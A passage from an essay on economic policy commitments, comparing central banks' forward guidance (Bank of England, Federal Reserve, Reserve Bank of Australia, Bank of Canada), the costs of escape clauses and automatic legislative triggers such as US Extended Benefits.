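A flood rule can work even if nobody believes in it beforehand, because announcing it doesn't affect the river, but a central bank's promise works only by changing what people believe. When a bank cannot cut its interest rate any further, it can still encourage borrowing by promising to keep the rate low for longer than people expected. By the time it has to keep the promise, people have already done the extra borrowing and spending, so if inflation is rising, the bank would rather raise the rate.

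Kydland and Prescott wanted simple rules, so that everyone could see when a policymaker broke one, and procedures that made the rules hard to change except in emergencies. They suggested, for example, that Congress pass rules that took effect only after two years. *Business Cycles and Time-consistent Economic Policy* (2004), the Nobel Prize's summary of their work, points out that such rules leave little room to respond to unexpected events. Later reformers mostly changed institutions instead. Governments in New Zealand, Sweden, Britain and the euro area gave independent central banks a fixed goal for inflation and let them decide how to reach it.

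### The Bank of England's 7%

In August 2013 the Bank of England's interest rate was 0.5%, unemployment was 7.8%, and inflation was above the 2% target. Its rate-setting committee said it did not intend to raise the rate at least until unemployment had fallen to 7%. The Bank's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) explains that the committee chose unemployment because it is less volatile than some other measures of the economy, statisticians seldom revise it much, and most people understand it.

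Unemployment was also a suitable condition because nobody could tell whether output per worker, which was unusually low, would recover. If it did, firms could meet rising demand without hiring many people, so unemployment would fall slowly and the interest rate would stay low for longer. If it did not, firms would hire more and unemployment would reach 7% sooner. The committee could therefore set the condition without forecasting output per worker.

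The promise would lapse if any of three conditions, which the Bank called "knockouts", was met. The first was that the committee thought inflation 18 to 24 months ahead was more likely than not to be at least 2.5%. Members judged this by averaging the probabilities for the two quarters in that period, so 48% for one and 54% for the other would have ended the promise. The second was that people's expectations of medium-term inflation were no longer "sufficiently well anchored", for which the Bank set no numerical threshold. The third was that another of the Bank's committees judged low rates to be a significant threat to financial stability that regulators could not contain by other means.

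If unemployment reached 7% or an escape clause applied, the Bank of England's committee had to reconsider its policy, but no change was automatic. In a letter to the finance minister, the Bank's governor, Carney (2013), called 7% a "way station". He added that, if the interest rate stayed at 0.5%, unemployment was as likely to reach 7% after the third quarter of 2016 as before. He also warned that this was not a promise to keep rates low for any particular period.

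The economy then grew faster than the Bank expected, and firms met the demand by hiring. *The Bank of England's inflation report and what it means* (Milas, 2013) reports that by November the Bank had brought forward the date it expected unemployment to reach 7% by 18 months. Milas, an economist, thought this premature and still expected to wait until 2016. City A.M.'s *Bank of England plays down faster fall in unemployment says Capital Economics* reports that the Bank put the chance of meeting the condition in the last quarter of 2014 at only two in five. In December the government's official forecaster, the OBR (2013), expected unemployment to reach 7% in the second quarter of 2015. Unemployment fell below 7% in February 2014.

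The Bank of England announced new guidance in February 2014, just before the old guidance ran out. Its *Inflation Report February 2014* (2014) says the committee would try to use up the economy's spare capacity over two to three years, and that when interest rates did rise, they would rise gradually and stay well below their pre-crisis average of 5%. The report put spare capacity at 1% to 1.5% of GDP. About half of this came from the gap between the unemployment rate, then 7.1%, and the 6% to 6.5% that the Bank thought sustainable.

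### What failed and what held

The forecast of when unemployment would reach 7% was wrong by about two and a half years, but the condition still worked. Anyone could see when unemployment reached 7%, and the committee reviewed its policy as it had said it would. None of the escape clauses had applied. Inflation had fallen to 2% in December, and the Bank put the chance that it would be at least 2.5% in 18 to 24 months at about one third.

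The committee also did as it had said and did not treat a rise as automatic. Smith (2017), in *The Bank of England Just Raised Interest Rates for the First Time*, reports that the first rise since 2007 came in November 2017, more than three and a half years after unemployment passed 7%. That rise only returned the rate to 0.5%, because the Bank had cut it in the meantime. With an automatic trigger, the Bank would have had to raise rates in early 2014, when it expected inflation to stay at or slightly below its target.

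Milas had told borrowers they could be "reasonably confident" that the interest rate would not rise before the second quarter of 2016, and this proved correct even though Milas was wrong about unemployment. A household deciding on a mortgage needed a forecast of the interest rate, and the date when unemployment would reach 7% was a poor guide to it.

Carney denied that the policy had failed and told reporters, including The Independent, that expected interest rates had stayed low despite the strong recovery. Low expected rates are weak evidence that the guidance worked, because falling inflation could also have kept them low.

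The main loss came from replacing a figure that anyone could look up with an estimate of spare capacity, which The Independent pointed out was impossible to confirm at the time. The output gap in Taylor's rule presents the same difficulty. *Carney incorporates spare capacity into forward guidance* (Johnstone, 2014) reports analysts' warnings that the policy was now confusing. A replacement needs to be ready when a rule reaches its review point, and the Bank had to design one in six months instead of three years.

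### The Federal Reserve, Australia and Canada

The US central bank had tried something similar eight months earlier. The Federal Reserve (2012) expected to keep its interest rate near zero at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5%, provided that it forecast inflation of no more than 2.5% one to two years ahead and that longer-term inflation expectations stayed anchored. Unemployment again fell faster than officials had predicted. In March 2014, before unemployment reached 6.5%, they replaced the numbers with a promise to consider a wide range of information.

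The Federal Reserve (2014) said that its intentions had not changed. One committee member, Narayana Kocherlakota, voted against the change, arguing that it made the Fed's commitment to raise inflation back to 2% less credible and added to uncertainty. According to Fox Business' *Excerpt on policy from March 18-19 FOMC minutes*, a couple of members would have preferred to promise low rates for as long as inflation forecasts stayed persistently below 2%, which would have kept a condition people could check. The Fed did not raise its rate until December 2015, so officials had evidently not dropped the threshold to raise rates sooner.

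From March 2020 Australia's central bank said it would not raise its interest rate until it was making progress towards full employment and was confident that inflation would stay within 2% to 3%. In November it changed the test from expected to actual inflation and said it did not expect a rise for at least three years. By February 2021 it expected no rise until "2024 at the earliest". It raised the rate in May 2022, as investingLive's *RBA November meeting minutes not ruling out larger hikes ahead* (2022) notes. The New Daily's *RBA moves to regain public trust after interest rates advice damages reputation* (2022) quotes the bank's admission of "considerable reputational damage".

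The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Review of the RBA's Approach to Forward Guidance* found that people had come to understand the promise mainly in terms of its date. The conditions were harder to explain. When the bank said that wages would need to grow faster before inflation could stay in its target range, many commentators concluded that it had a target for wages.

A second policy made the date hard to drop. The bank was also holding down the interest rate on three-year government bonds, which made sense only if its own rate would stay low for about three years. Shortening the promise would have undermined the bond policy. In November 2021, after inflation came in higher than expected and the market rate on those bonds had already risen above the bank's target, the bank abandoned the bond policy and dropped the date from its statement.

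Canada's experience shows that a date need not do this much harm. In April 2009 its central bank said it expected to hold its rate until the end of June 2010, "conditional on the outlook for inflation". It withdrew the promise in April 2010 and raised the rate in early June. In *Extraordinary Forward Guidance in Canada During the Pandemic*, a Bank of Canada staff paper, Sutherland (2026) considers these moves consistent with the original wording. During the pandemic the bank promised to wait until the economy had used up its spare capacity, and in October 2020 it forecast that this would not happen until sometime in 2023. It then revised the forecast twice, each time to an earlier date.

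| | Condition | Timing the bank gave | First rate rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2013 | Unemployment falls to 7% | As likely after the third quarter of 2016 as before | November 2017 |
| United States, 2012 | Unemployment falls to 6.5% | Mid-2015, in earlier guidance | December 2015 |
| Australia, 2021 | Actual inflation stays at 2–3% | 2024 at the earliest | May 2022 |
| Canada, 2020 | No spare capacity, inflation sustainably at 2% | Into 2023 | March 2022 |

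Britain and the United States had the easier problem. Their conditions were met early, but inflation was low, so waiting longer did little harm. In the pandemic, inflation rose while the promises were in force, and keeping them became damaging.

### What an exception costs

A central bank in that position must either break its promise or let inflation rise. Escape clauses are meant to prevent this choice, but they weaken the promise because people allow for the chance that it will lapse. Suppose markets expect a rate of 2% in two years and the bank promises 0.5%. Each 0.1-point fall in the expected rate adds 1 billion to output now. There is a 10% chance of an inflation surge, in which keeping the promise would do 80 billion of damage, and a separate 20% chance of a mild boom, in which keeping it would do 5 billion. If an escape clause covers the event, the bank raises the rate to 3%. The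 gains and costs below are in billions.

| Exceptions | Expected rate | Gain now | Expected cost of keeping the promise | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Surge | 0.75% | 12.5 | 1 | 11.5 |
| Surge and boom | 1.25% | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 |

The exception for a surge reduces the gain by 2.5 billion and avoids 8 billion of expected damage, while the exception for a boom reduces the gain by 5 billion and avoids only 1 billion. A good escape clause therefore covers events that are rare and very costly. Adding exceptions for common, minor problems soon eliminates the value of the promise.

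The table assumes that people believe the promise exactly as written. If they already expect the bank to abandon it in a surge, writing the clause down leaves the expected rate at 0.75% and keeps the bank from looking dishonest when it raises the rate. Sutherland thinks market professionals understand these limits, but the public and the media tend to hear a promise. The limits therefore belong in speeches and interviews as well as in the formal statement.

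Somebody also has to decide when an exception applies. The Bank of England's inflation clause used a precise probability, but the committee that had made the promise also estimated that probability. Sutherland recommends tying promises to forecasts, because a bank that waits for actual inflation to rise will act too late. The Canadian evidence in the same paper makes me doubt that this is enough. In January 2022 the Bank of Canada forecast that inflation would peak at 5.1% and fall to 3% by the end of the year. It peaked at 8.1% in June. Throughout the period the bank forecast that inflation would return to target, so a clause that relied on its forecasts would have given little protection. The ratio of job vacancies to unemployed people, which anyone could calculate, had already returned to its 2019 average by July 2021. A clause could end the promise if either the inflation forecast or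 this ratio passes a set level.

### Triggers written into law

A legislature can remove officials' choice over whether to follow a rule. The US Extended Benefits programme, which Congress created in 1970, gives up to 13 more weeks of benefits to people who have used up their ordinary unemployment benefits. The extra weeks start when the share of insured workers claiming benefits in a state averages at least 5% over 13 weeks and is at least 120% of its average in the same weeks of the previous two years. States can adopt additional triggers. No official has to announce a recession first, and governors cannot spend the money on something else.

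This makes the promise much more believable than a central bank's, but it also makes any flaw in the formula binding. Suppose a state's rate rises from 3% to 5.5% and stays there. In the first year it is 183% of the average for the previous two years, and in the second 129%, so the benefits continue. In the third year it is 100%, so the benefits stop, even though finding a job is just as hard. This became a problem after the 2008 financial crisis, and in December 2010 Congress temporarily let states include a third past year in the comparison. Congress also voted separate emergency benefits in 2008 and 2020, so much of the help still depended on decisions made at the time, despite the automatic rule.

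The Sahm trigger of 2024 shows the opposite risk. If Congress had written automatic payments into law, only a new law could have stopped roughly 200 billion dollars from going out during a false alarm. Automatic triggers suit programmes where a mistake is cheap or corrects itself, such as extended unemployment benefits, because people who have jobs receive nothing during a false alarm.

### Binding rules or judgement

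Most people in the current debate about central banks reject formulas. In *Current Issues in Forward Guidance*, an International Monetary Fund note that gives the author's own views, Adrian (2026) recommends explicit promises about interest rates only sparingly, mainly when rates cannot fall further, and says they should depend on the state of the economy and include escape clauses. At other times, Adrian wants central banks to explain how they would respond in a few scenarios, without committing to any of those responses. Adrian considers judgement "indispensable" because the same rise in inflation can call for different responses depending on its cause.

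Others want to go further and drop guidance. Brookings' *What is a 'reaction function' in central banking?* reports that the Federal Reserve removed the forward-looking language from its statement in June 2026, at the first meeting under its new chair, Kevin Warsh. Warsh argues that announcing a likely path makes officials slow to change course, and that it makes market prices less informative because they then reflect what the Fed has said instead of what traders think about the economy. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, regrets having felt bound by guidance. The bank had said it would finish buying bonds before raising rates, which delayed its first rise.

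Warsh's critics accept silence about the next decision but want to know how the Fed makes decisions. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the Fed changed course because the facts changed or because it changed its mind. Warsh replied that markets had been calm since the change in communication. A few calm weeks are weak evidence, because the lack of a stated policy should cause problems mainly when something goes wrong.

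It is also unclear how much harm guidance did in the pandemic. The economist Christina Romer blames it in part for the Fed's long delay in raising rates. Sutherland replies that the main error was in the forecasts, and cites a study which found that the European Central Bank could have done little better with the information available at the time. Both explanations can be true, and they are hard to separate because most rich countries' central banks both gave guidance and underestimated inflation.

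When a rule fires repeatedly, an organisation can measure the value of overriding it. The river town's alert sounds in 31 seasons out of 100, and a flood follows in 24 of them. Suppose the council overrides the rule in five of the 31. Each override saves 6 million in preparation and costs 15 million if the flood comes. If only one of the five has a flood, the overrides save 15 million over the 100 seasons. If the council picks alerts no better than chance, an average of 3.87 of the five will have floods, and the overrides will lose about 28 million. Overrides save money only if the council can pick out alerts with less than a 40% chance of a flood, when the average is 77%. The town should therefore record every override and its reason, and remove the council's power to override if the record is poor.

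### When a revision is legitimate

Rules sometimes have to change, since a council in 1970 could not have anticipated everything that would matter in 2026. But people who relied on a rule need to be able to tell an honest correction from an excuse. It helps to set a date for revisions in advance, name who can make them, state the reasons, and make no changes while the rule's condition is being met.

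When review dates are agreed in advance, as in the Thames plan, the timing of a change reveals nothing about the motive. Neither the Bank of England nor the Federal Reserve had such a date in 2014. Each changed its guidance because its threshold was close, which invited the suspicion that it wanted to avoid what would follow.

The authority should not rest only with the body that the rule constrains. The Bank of England sensibly gave its financial stability clause to a different committee, even though both committees belonged to the Bank. Its other two clauses lacked this protection. Stated reasons are useful mostly when they name the fact that changed. The Bank's February 2014 report does this well, explaining how fast unemployment had fallen, why, and what the committee now believed about spare capacity. The Fed's statement says only that unemployment was nearing 6.5%, though the Federal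 Reserve's *Chair Yellen's Press Conference* (2014) gives a fuller explanation.

The ban on changing a rule while its condition is being met, or is about to be, matters most, because that is when time inconsistency makes abandoning the rule tempting. This is why it is hard for outsiders to judge Anthropic's loosening of its security standard eight days before a model release that required it. The Bank of England handled this problem well. It published new guidance in February 2014 but left its old promise in force until unemployment passed 7%, when the promise "ceased to apply" (Bank of England, *Inflation Report May 2014*, 2014).

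Congress altered the benefits formula during a period of high unemployment, which breaks the ban, but it did so to pay more than the rule required, so nobody who had relied on the rule was worse off. A ban could therefore apply only to changes that let the rule-maker do less than it promised.

The river town could add all this to its rule in a few lines:

> The council may change the trigger, the action or the budget only at its November meeting, after the town engineer has published a report on the past season. Changes take effect the following May. Between May and October the council may spend more than this rule requires but not less, unless the regional river service confirms in writing that the alert was an error.
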